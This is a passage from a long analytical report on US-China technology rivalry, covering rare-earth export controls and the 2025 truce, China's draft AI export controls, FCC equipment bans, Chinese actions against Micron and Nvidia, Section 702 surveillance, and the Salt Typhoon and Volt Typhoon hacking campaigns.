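The rare-earth licenses worked much faster. In May 2025 China exported 1,238 tons of rare-earth magnets, 74% less than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago assembly plant for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan. Within a month of the April announcement, European prices of dysprosium and terbium had tripled, to $850 and $3,000 a kilogram respectively, according to the price agency Argus.

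The United States then made concessions. When the administration promised Nvidia licenses for the H20 that July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Huang's lobbying may also have contributed to the decision. BIS withdrew its restrictions on chip design software under the same trade deal. By August, Chinese magnet exports were back to 6,146 tons, about five times the May figure.

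Yttrium stayed scarce, and its European price rose about 4,400% between January and November 2025. Chipmakers worried about coatings for their etching machines, but Nvidia's output kept growing. So far, the mineral controls have influenced the AI contest more by stopping car factories than by stopping chip factories. The car factory shutdowns gave the US government a reason to ease its own controls.

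### The truce

Trump answered the October 2025 package by threatening an additional 100% tariff. He and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30 and agreed to a one-year trade truce. China suspended the October package, most of which had not yet taken effect, and its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended its rule on subsidiaries.

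The two governments described the result differently. The White House announced that China would issue general licenses, which cover repeated shipments, and called this the "de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023. China's published notices are much narrower. The gallium notice (商务部, 2025) suspends only one clause of the 2024 ban, until November 27, 2026.

In November 2026 both governments extended the suspensions for about two months:

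| Measure | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese licenses for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended to January 27, 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Chinese licenses for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
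| Chinese controls on five more rare earths, know-how and foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended to January 10, 2027 |
| US rule on subsidiaries of listed companies | September 2025 | Suspended to January 10, 2027 |

Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China also extended its suspension of export bans on 16 American organizations by two months. Reuters reported that the two sides were still negotiating a lasting deal and that Trump and Xi expected to meet in Shenzhen later in November (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). On November 24 the ministry extended the gallium suspension, also by two months. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, called that extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use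 item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Global Rift saw the short rare-earth extension as a reminder that China can resume the controls at any time.

The truce covers only the measures listed in it. In June 2026, China banned dual-use exports to ten more American organizations, as Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reported. The United States issued its remote-access rule in November, days after extending the truce.

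The suspended American rule, which BIS calls the Affiliates Rule, would apply Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed organizations. Without it, a listed company can set up an unlisted subsidiary, and BIS has to find the subsidiary and add it to the list by name. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) only delays the rule, which returns automatically after January 10 unless BIS acts again. The suspension makes little difference to sales of advanced AI chips, because every company with a Chinese parent needs a license for those anyway. It matters more for less advanced chips, parts and tools that an unlisted Chinese company can buy freely.

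### How quickly other countries can replace Chinese supply

Gallium is the easiest of the restricted minerals to produce outside China, because an existing alumina refinery can add a recovery unit within two or three years. In October 2025 the American, Australian and Japanese governments backed a unit at an Alcoa refinery in Western Australia that would produce up to 100 tons a year, more than a tenth of world output. Keeping such a unit in business will be harder than building it if China ends its restrictions and the price falls again.

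The US Defense Department tried to solve that problem for rare earths in July 2025. It guaranteed MP Materials, which owns the large American mine, a ten-year minimum price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in magnets. MP's second magnet factory, planned for 2028, would bring the company's capacity to 10,000 tons of magnets a year, compared with the roughly 58,000 tons China exported in 2024.

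Dysprosium and terbium will take longer, since few deposits outside China and Myanmar are rich in them. The Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025, the first commercial production outside China in many years. After the 2010 cutoff, Japan lent money to Lynas, built up stocks and redesigned products, but more than a decade later it still bought around 60% of its rare earths from China, down from about 90%. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that China would still refine around 80% of the world's rare earths in 2035.

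China also restricts the knowledge that competitors would need. It suspended its notice on rare-earth know-how under the truce, but the truce did not affect a separate catalog of prohibited technologies, which has barred exports of the methods for separating rare earths and making magnets since December 2023.

### The draft controls on AI technology

The ministry now proposes to use the same catalog for AI. The catalog is separate from the dual-use list and covers know-how instead of goods. In 2020 the ministry added technology for recommending content to individual users, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. According to the law firm Akin, that revision also covered voice and other interfaces for AI, and a later draft narrowed this entry to Chinese and minority languages.

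On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export controls (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 and require licenses for the other 26. The prohibited AI technologies include software that generates and mutates malicious code, models trained on the most sensitive national data, and high-performance agents for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work. Technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI would need a license.

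荣智慧 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, went through the draft's technical thresholds. The core technology of a large model would need a license if the model met any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- the model ranks among the world's ten most capable

The first number was also the American AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling unpublished weights. It is about 30 times the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3, which was roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That estimate multiplies the 37 billion parameters V3 used for each token by its 14.8 trillion training tokens and by 6, the usual approximation for operations per parameter per token. The third condition is odd because a model can stop needing a license when a competitor releases a better one.

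The draft would cover agents that can, for example, coordinate at least 60 copies at once or choose reliably among at least 200 outside tools. It also covers designs for chips at 14 nanometers or finer, and the networking and scheduling technology for clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips. A Chinese company could still sell the finished chips abroad, but it would need a license to sell the designs or to build a complete 10,000-chip computing center for a customer in the Gulf.

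The draft treats open-weight models leniently. It does not cover anything already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases would get automatic licenses, which the ministry's spokesperson said would amount to approval on filing (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Chinese companies that build and run their own data centers abroad or have their chips made there would also get automatic licenses. In July 2026 Trivium China, a consultancy, had discussed reports that the ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls, and expected that these could change how Chinese companies release their weights. The draft is milder than that suggested, but a developer would still have to notify the ministry before publishing a restricted model, and the ministry could later make approval harder to get.

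The controls do not cover online access, so a foreign customer can use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API, the interface through which other programs send it requests. Installing the model on the customer's own servers would count as an export. BIS long made much the same distinction between selling chips and renting them out. As with rented chips, a model that stays on a Chinese company's servers remains under Chinese jurisdiction.

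荣智慧 lists Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Moonshot and Alibaba have published the weights of the first two, so the controls would mainly affect ERNIE, which is closed. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten, and it would also fall outside the controls because its weights are public.

The policy's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalog comes into force, exporters must register with the ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports already under way. They must state the recipient, country, technology, intended use and expected price. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign control. The ministry therefore learns of a deal before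 it closes, although registration is not an application for permission.

Manus developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks of the announcement. They prohibited the acquisition in April 2026, and in August Manus said it was independent again. The case shows why the ministry wants advance notice of such sales, which it would expect under the new rule.

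The spokesperson said the revision was routine and targeted no country. But Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, argued in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the catalog stops foreigners from "cherry-picking" Chinese technology while their governments restrict China's research. Either way, the draft gives China much less power over others than its rare-earth licenses do. A car company may have to stop production if it cannot get Chinese dysprosium, but if it cannot install a Chinese AI model, it can use an American model or download an older Chinese one.

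## Banning the other side's equipment, chips and software from networks

A government that depends on a rival's equipment can protect itself by removing it. Modern equipment needs software updates and often remote maintenance, so its maker can usually change how it works after the sale, even without a hidden device. The maker's government may be able to order such a change. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist intelligence work. American law lets the government demand data from US companies even when they store it abroad.

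Besides paying for new equipment, a country that removes foreign equipment imposes on itself the cutoff it feared, though it chooses when. It also gives up some interdependence, because the foreign supplier then has less business to lose in a conflict.

### Huawei, ZTE and the Clean Network

In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee advised American carriers not to buy from Huawei or ZTE, China's two largest makers of telephone network equipment. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying their equipment. In June 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, designated both companies as security threats, which barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on their products.

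Congress told the FCC to publish a list of dangerous equipment and services, known as the Covered List. The FCC can add to it only at the direction of national security authorities. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone may import or sell them. Since November 2022 the agency has refused to authorize listed equipment, which keeps new models out of the whole country.

Older models stayed on sale until 2026. That June a notice from the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026) banned further imports and sales of equipment listed before 2025. Owners may keep using what they have. For cameras from Hikvision and Dahua, the ban covers only sensitive uses, such as police work and government buildings. One installer had told the agency that all its revenue came from Hikvision products. In July the FCC's *Protecting Against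 National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) extended the ban on new models to other companies' devices if they contain "logic-bearing" hardware, such as processors, from a listed company. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*, reported that the commission had also voted to block the Chinese laboratories that test devices before authorization.

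The State Department tried to spread the bans abroad through its 2020 Clean Network program, which asked governments and companies to keep Chinese suppliers out of mobile networks, app stores, cloud services and undersea cables. By the end of that year, the department counted more than 50 countries and 180 telecommunications companies as members. Membership was not legally binding, and the Biden administration dropped the name.

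American chip controls probably did more than the program to change Britain's policy. In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. In July it told carriers to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027, because the new controls would force Huawei to use unfamiliar parts that British experts could not vouch for.

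### The cost of replacement

Congress also pays small carriers, many of them rural, to remove and destroy their Huawei and ZTE equipment and buy replacements. It at first provided only $1.9 billion toward $4.98 billion in approved costs. The FCC could therefore cover about 39.5% of approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026). In December 2024 Congress let the agency borrow the missing $3.08 billion, which it repaid in September 2026 after selling radio frequencies.

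The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) counted 53 of 126 applications (42%) as complete in June 2026, a month after most carriers' deadline. The agency had approved $1.49 billion in claims. About 35% of the carriers that filed progress reports had trouble getting new equipment, twice the share six months earlier. Others were short of workers or waiting for permits.

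Even after a provider removes banned equipment, its disposal can be hard to verify. A Utah provider admitted it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its foreign equipment and agreed to pay $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

This applies only to carriers with two million customers or fewer. The largest American carriers had bought little from Huawei, so a country whose main networks run on Huawei equipment would have much more to replace. The security motive is fairly clear, because no large American company makes complete mobile networks. The main commercial beneficiaries are Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung.

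### Undersea cables and Chinese carriers

An undersea cable needs an FCC license to land in the United States. In 2020 American security agencies opposed the Hong Kong end of a Pacific cable backed by Google and Facebook, although ships had already laid most of the cable. The companies gave up the Hong Kong link and used the branches to Taiwan and the Philippines.

Under rules adopted in 2025, the FCC by default refuses submarine cable licenses to certain applicants controlled by a foreign adversary, CyberScoop reported. Applicants must also certify that a cable will use nothing on the Covered List, according to the Federal Register's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025). In June 2026 the FCC began requiring licenses for companies that own or operate the terminal equipment at the end of a cable, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine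 Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures*. Akin's *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime* notes that such a company can disrupt a cable or manipulate the data it carries without owning the cable.

The FCC has had less success with equipment already on land. Between 2019 and 2022 it denied or revoked the licenses of China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. The House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (2026) found that all three still had equipment and network connections in the United States, because the FCC had restricted only what they could sell. A compliance officer at China Unicom's American subsidiary told investigators that the subsidiary could not guarantee its parent's global unit complied with US law.

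The committee also found unusual internet routing around the time of Chinese hacking campaigns. The timing alone does not show that the carriers took part, and Beijing disputes the findings, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing Contests House Salt Typhoon Report as Congress Weighs a Wider Cleanup*.

### From named companies to foreign factories

Until December 2025, every entry on the FCC's Covered List named a company. The agency has since added whole categories of foreign-made products. In *The FCC Covered List*, Badgi (2026) treats this change as a matter of economic policy as well as security.

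| Added | Foreign-made products | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drones and their critical parts | Toy drones, models on a Pentagon list, products with enough American content |
| March 2026 | Consumer routers | Models with temporary approval, including some from Netgear and Amazon |
| July 2026 | Networked power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid | Models eligible for a US manufacturing tax credit |
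| July 2026 | Mobile, networked robots over 4.4 pounds | Vehicles, medical devices, fixed factory robots |

The rules apply to every foreign country but mainly target China, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). A router that an American company designs in California and has assembled in Taiwan still counts as foreign.

In its router notice, the FCC (2026) cited security agencies' determination that Chinese hackers had used foreign-made routers to attack American infrastructure. In one of the best-documented cases, the Justice Department said in January 2024 that most of the routers in the network of hijacked devices were Cisco and Netgear models so old that their makers no longer issued security updates. The lack of updates was a greater weakness in that case than where the routers were made.

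The conditions for an exemption suggest a second motive, which is to move production to the United States. Applicants must say who owns the company and who controls its software updates, which are sensible security questions. But they must also justify making the router abroad, submit a dated plan to produce it in the United States and report progress every quarter. The exception for inverters is even harder to explain on security grounds, because a tax credit does not stop anyone from controlling an inverter remotely.

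Under the FCC's existing rules, the router ban would have blocked software updates, including security fixes, for routers that Americans already owned, which could have made networks less safe. The agency waived that restriction, and the waiver now runs until 2029.

### China's security reviews

The Chinese government began replacing foreign technology in earnest after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance. In 2014 it dropped the American company Symantec and the Russian company Kaspersky from its list of approved antivirus suppliers. In 2022 it ordered state-owned companies to replace foreign office and business software by 2027.

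China's main legal tool is the cybersecurity review. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, can examine products bought by operators of "critical information infrastructure," such as banks, power companies and telephone carriers. If a product fails, the operators must stop buying it.

In March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened a review of Micron, the largest American memory maker. Seven weeks later it announced that Micron's products had "relatively serious" security problems and told infrastructure operators to stop buying them. It published no technical findings. Micron defended the security of its products and estimated that about half its sales to companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong were at risk. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centers in China.

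Memory products can carry malicious code, because a solid-state drive has its own small processor and software. But the timing of the review suggests retaliation, since it began three months after BIS put YMTC, a Chinese competitor of Micron, on the Entity List. China could also replace Micron's products, because Samsung and SK Hynix made the same kinds of memory.

The case against foreign security software is stronger, because such programs can read almost everything on a computer and their makers update them constantly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point. The US government had used similar reasoning in 2024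 when it banned sales of Kaspersky's software. Chinese security companies gain customers from Beijing's ban whatever its motive.

### Nvidia and the Chinese regulators

Chinese companies could not replace Nvidia's chips as easily as Micron's. The government restricted Nvidia's chips in stages, mostly through unpublished instructions.

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the United States promised to license exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the chip's security risks and provide documents. The CAC cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. Its security chief, David Reber, added that a built-in "kill switch"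 would be a gift to hackers.

Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. The Financial Times reported that some were offended by Commerce Secretary Lutnick's remark in July that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The remark gave them a reason to worry about dependence whether or not the chip contained a tracker.

In September China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law after buying the network company Mellanox in 2020. Two days later the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Regulators had reportedly concluded that Chinese processors now performed as well as the Nvidia products that US rules allowed. That reasoning concerns performance rather than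 security, so it is good evidence of industrial policy.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had required new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. Under the rules, projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Some local governments also cut electricity prices for data centers that used domestic chips, which helped offset the chips' higher power consumption.

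After Washington allowed sales of the more powerful H200, Beijing restricted the chip more tightly than Washington did. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chip was not permitted. ByteDance and Tencent finally received H200s in August, but only about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

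By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because at $25,000 to $30,000 each the chips would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion, more than six times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter that had just ended. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales, or the stockpile was smaller than the two people said.

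The import limits raise costs for Chinese companies. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $860,000) on the mainland's unofficial market in October, triple the price a year earlier, AsiaOne reported.

Officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should give priority to Chinese processors for running them. That division better fits a fear of shutdown, since losing the training chips would delay a company's next model but leave its existing services running. A fear of spying would not lead to it, because the training chips would hold the company's most valuable unreleased models. The division also gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a large market that their products can already serve.

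China may still admit Nvidia's weaker products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. The companies presumably expect Beijing to allow the cards in, even though it rejected another card from the same family a year earlier.

### What anyone has found inside the equipment

The most thorough public examination of Huawei's products took place in Britain, where a center that Huawei paid for and British intelligence supervised began studying the company's equipment and source code in 2010. Its oversight board reported in 2019 that Huawei's software engineering had serious defects, but British experts did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Accidental defects can still be as useful to a spy as a planted backdoor, and they are much easier to deny. In 2020, American officials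 told allies that Huawei could secretly use the access that carriers build for police wiretaps. Huawei denied it, and the officials published no proof.

In November 2024, during a commercial dispute between the manufacturer Deye and its American partner Sol-Ark, someone in China remotely disabled Chinese-made inverters in the United States, according to Reuters. The report did not establish how many stopped working.

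The clearest evidence of hidden additions concerns American products, though the manufacturers apparently did not make the additions. Documents that Snowden leaked describe how the National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign buyers, installed surveillance tools and sent it on. A photograph published with the documents in 2014 shows staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco said it did not work with any government to weaken its products. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips to catch smugglers.

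Nobody has published evidence of a tracker or shutdown function in the H20. The CAC based its case on what American lawmakers wanted and what Nvidia could supposedly build. But Nvidia cannot easily prove that the chip has no such function, because it has tens of billions of transistors and outsiders cannot fully inspect its software.

The Chip Security Act, now part of the final defense bill, would make Nvidia's position harder to defend. If Nvidia had to build in a location check, it could no longer say that its chips have no tracking function, though it could still truthfully say that they send none of their owners' data abroad. Chinese inspectors would have to trust that the software only checks location. Foster's proposed operating license would go further and create the remote shutdown that Nvidia has denied its chips contain.

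Supporters of location checks can answer that an honest buyer has little to hide. If BIS has licensed a chip for Shenzhen, the check only confirms that the chip is there. An operating license would also require the buyer to trust that Washington will not change its rules again.

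## State hacking of networks and the advantage of owning the hub

Governments ban each other's equipment partly because its maker could let spies in, but hackers often get in without the maker's help. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) lists suppliers whose devices the Chinese state hacking group Volt Typhoon has broken into. Most of these suppliers are American, including Cisco, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks.

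State hackers mainly want to steal information (espionage) or to gain hidden access to infrastructure so they can disrupt it in a later crisis (pre-positioning). No treaty forbids peacetime espionage, and both governments run large agencies for it. Pre-positioning alarms governments more because the access is useful mainly for an attack. The controls of a water plant hold few secrets, but a hacker who can operate them could cut off water to a naval base. Officials therefore treat pre-positioning as a threat of force. Lawyers disagree about whether the UN Charter's ban on such threats covers access that nobody has used or announced.

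It is often hard to tell whether an intrusion is meant for spying or sabotage, because a hacker who can copy the traffic passing through a router can usually switch the router off too. Analysts have to infer the purpose from whom the hackers target and what they take.

### Getting data by legal order

A government with jurisdiction over a hub may not need to hack it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets American intelligence agencies require communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. A special court approves the scope of collection once a year, but the agencies choose individual targets, by email address or phone number, without a warrant for each.

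In June 2013, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden that revealed how the agencies used this power. Through the PRISM program, the government obtained messages from internet companies such as Google and Microsoft. In "upstream" collection, the NSA compelled the companies that control the telecommunications backbone to help collect them, according to an oversight board's report quoted in Techdirt's *Privacy And Civil Liberties Board Mostly Unconcerned About PRISM Or Backbone Tapping*. The court found in 2011 that the NSA was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, about 91% of them directly from internet companies rather than from the backbone.

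The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, estimates that the program had 349,823 targets in 2025, nearly four times as many as in 2013. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the government credits Section 702 with contributing to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing.

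A legal order served on a company has advantages over a break-in. The company finds the right account, supplies its contents in readable form if it holds the encryption keys, and keeps doing so while the order lasts. The target has no intrusion to discover. But the company cannot supply messages in readable form if only the sender and recipient can decrypt them.

The power also depends on Congress. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, after Democrats refused to extend it because they objected to President Trump's choice of acting intelligence director, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Collection continued because the court had approved it for another year in March. The Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, calculates that this approval runs until March 17, 2027. As of November 18, negotiators had not agreed on whether to renew the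 law through the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

The dispute in Congress is mostly about Americans' privacy. Agencies also collect the messages of Americans who communicate with foreign targets, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant. It made 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center argues in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* that the law has let the government evade privacy protections. The warrant requirement that critics want would not protect foreign users in places such as Shanghai or Berlin.

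American agencies can get email from Microsoft by sending the company an order. China's government can demand data from Chinese companies too, but the American officials it most wants to watch seldom use those companies' services. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organizations. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone and got into the account of Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, whose department runs the export controls on chips.

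The US government also hacks when a hub is outside its jurisdiction. Documents that The New York Times and Der Spiegel published in 2014 describe how the NSA broke into servers at Huawei's headquarters. The agency wanted to learn about the company's ties to the Chinese military and to exploit Huawei equipment in other countries, because many NSA targets used it. This fits the theory of weaponized interdependence well, but neither government publishes a list of its break-ins, so outsiders cannot measure how much the legal route reduces US hacking.

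### Salt Typhoon

Owning a hub also gives foreign spies a reason to break into it. A 1994 American law requires telephone companies to build systems that let police carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 investigators found that a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had accessed some of these systems. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had copied information related to court-ordered surveillance. Such information could show Chinese intelligence which of its agents the FBI had discovered.

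The hackers also stole call records and listened to a small number of people in government and politics. The companies they hacked included AT&T, Verizon, Viasat, Charter and Windstream, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). T-Mobile found the intruders early. Its security chief and three colleagues went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the compromised system's cable.

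In August 2025 the FBI said that the campaign had affected at least 200 American organizations and reached 80 countries. That month, agencies from 13 countries, including Germany, Japan and Britain, described the activity in *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2025). The hackers had been active since at least 2021 and had also broken into hotel and transport networks. The agencies warned that Chinese intelligence could combine data from these networks to follow people's communications and movements around the world.

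The hackers did not need unusual skill to get in. NSA, CISA and FBI reported that the hackers had used publicly known flaws, one of them public since 2018, and no previously unknown ones. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that American officials had also been warned about two years before the hack was discovered, when a report for the government's cyber agency, withheld from the public, described weaknesses in telephone networks as "perilous".

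The 13 countries' agencies linked the activity to three Chinese companies that serve the Chinese military and the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency. The advisory lists technical traces that defenders can look for in their own systems. It does not explain how the agencies identified the companies, so outsiders have to take the attribution on trust. The number of governments that signed makes the attribution somewhat more credible, although several may have relied on the same American intelligence. The Chinese government denies involvement and says the United States is spreading disinformation.

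Some independent evidence makes the agencies' description of private companies hacking for the Chinese state easier to believe. In February 2024 someone published internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai contractor. The files show the company selling hacking services to Chinese security agencies, though they are not about Salt Typhoon.

The House committee's report on Chinese carriers adds little to this. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one carrier's network appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used, but carriers pass along traffic for many customers.

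### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is the main case of alleged pre-positioning. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that the group began breaking into infrastructure on Guam and the American mainland in mid-2021. Guam, an American island, has large air and naval bases that the US military would use in a war over Taiwan. In May 2023, Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis.

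In February 2024, American agencies went further and judged that the hackers were preparing "disruptive or destructive cyberattacks" in case of a major crisis or conflict. The American Hospital Association (AHA) sent the agencies' joint advisory to its members as *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024). The agencies had confirmed intrusions mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. In some networks, the hackers had kept access for at least five years.

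One victim was the electricity and water utility of Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000 people. The security company Dragos found that the hackers had been in the utility's network for more than 300 days and had taken information about how it operated its grid. The utility probably had no diplomatic or commercial secrets that a spy would want.

In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American network company Lumen, reported on what it calls Silent Train, the network of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon uses to hide its route to victims. The researchers had notified hundreds of victims over three years, including telephone companies, defense contractors, universities doing military research, and water, rail and energy companies. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who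 said that Energy Department facilities were also affected.

The victims were concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas, which have major military bases and the networks that support operations in the Pacific. Black Lotus Labs sees this as a sign of pre-positioning. But its lead researcher, Mike Horka, says in *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) that the hackers also took documents about military operations, and that he thought they were combining espionage with pre-positioning. Many of the newly reported victims would interest any spy. The case for pre-positioning therefore rests mostly on the small utilities and the victims' locations, and nobody has publicly shown that Volt Typhoon has disrupted anything.

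China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published several reports in 2024 claiming that American agencies had invented Volt Typhoon to win larger budgets and preserve Section 702. It pointed to internet addresses that it linked to a ransomware gang. This is weak evidence against state involvement, because unrelated hackers often use the same hijacked or rented machines. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made indirect remarks in private, at a December 2024 meeting in Geneva, that the Americans present understood as an admission of China's role in the hacking and a warning about Taiwan. These remarks prove little, because they were ambiguous and are known only from one side's account. If the Americans understood them correctly, though, China was using its access to American networks as a deterrent, which required letting the United States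 know about that access.

### China's accusations against the United States

On October 19, 2025, the MSS said it had "irrefutable evidence" that the NSA had hacked the National Time Service Center in Xi'an. The center keeps China's standard time, which telephone networks, banks and power grids use to synchronize their systems. The ministry's account gives three stages:

- From March 2022 the NSA allegedly used flaws in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to steal information from employees' phones. The ministry did not name the brand.
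- From April 2023 it allegedly used stolen passwords to enter the center's computers, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Says It Found Evidence of US Cyber Attack on State Agency* (2025).
- Between August 2023 and June 2024 it allegedly used 42 hacking tools against the center's internal networks and tried to reach a high-precision timing system, so that it could later disable it.

The last allegation is that the NSA was pre-positioning for an attack. According to Cui (2025), in *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*, the ministry warned that such an attack could have caused power cuts, paralyzed transport and even made space launches fail. The ministry did not report that the NSA had disrupted anything.

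The ministry's WeChat post contained no technical evidence, but China's computer emergency response center released a technical analysis at about the same time. The analysis described some of the tools and found that one closely resembled DanderSpritz, software that researchers attribute to the NSA. This contradicts Rescana, a security company that relied on news reports and concluded that China had published no technical evidence.

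The resemblance to DanderSpritz is a clue, but an anonymous group leaked DanderSpritz in 2017, so other hackers have had years to copy it. Outside researchers would need the tools that investigators found in Xi'an to test the comparison. The security company SentinelOne argued in 2024 that Chinese accusations mostly recycled leaked American documents and offered little technical data. The analysis of the time center intrusion was more detailed than the accusations SentinelOne described, but it gave outsiders less to check than the 13-country advisory did.

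The US Embassy did not directly address the accusation. American agencies have the skills for such an operation and had planned for similar ones. A 2012 presidential directive that Snowden leaked told officials to identify foreign systems that the United States might attack. This makes the accusation plausible, but it remains unproven. If the NSA did break in, the reasoning applied to Volt Typhoon should apply here too. China had grounds to suspect more than spying because a timekeeping center holds few political secrets.

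In 2022 China accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research, and said nearly all the activity took place during American working hours. In December 2024 it said an American intelligence agency had stolen trade secrets from an advanced materials institute and a large energy technology company. In both China and the United States, the accusing government usually controls the evidence and decides what to publish.

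### Chipmakers, AI companies and data centers as targets

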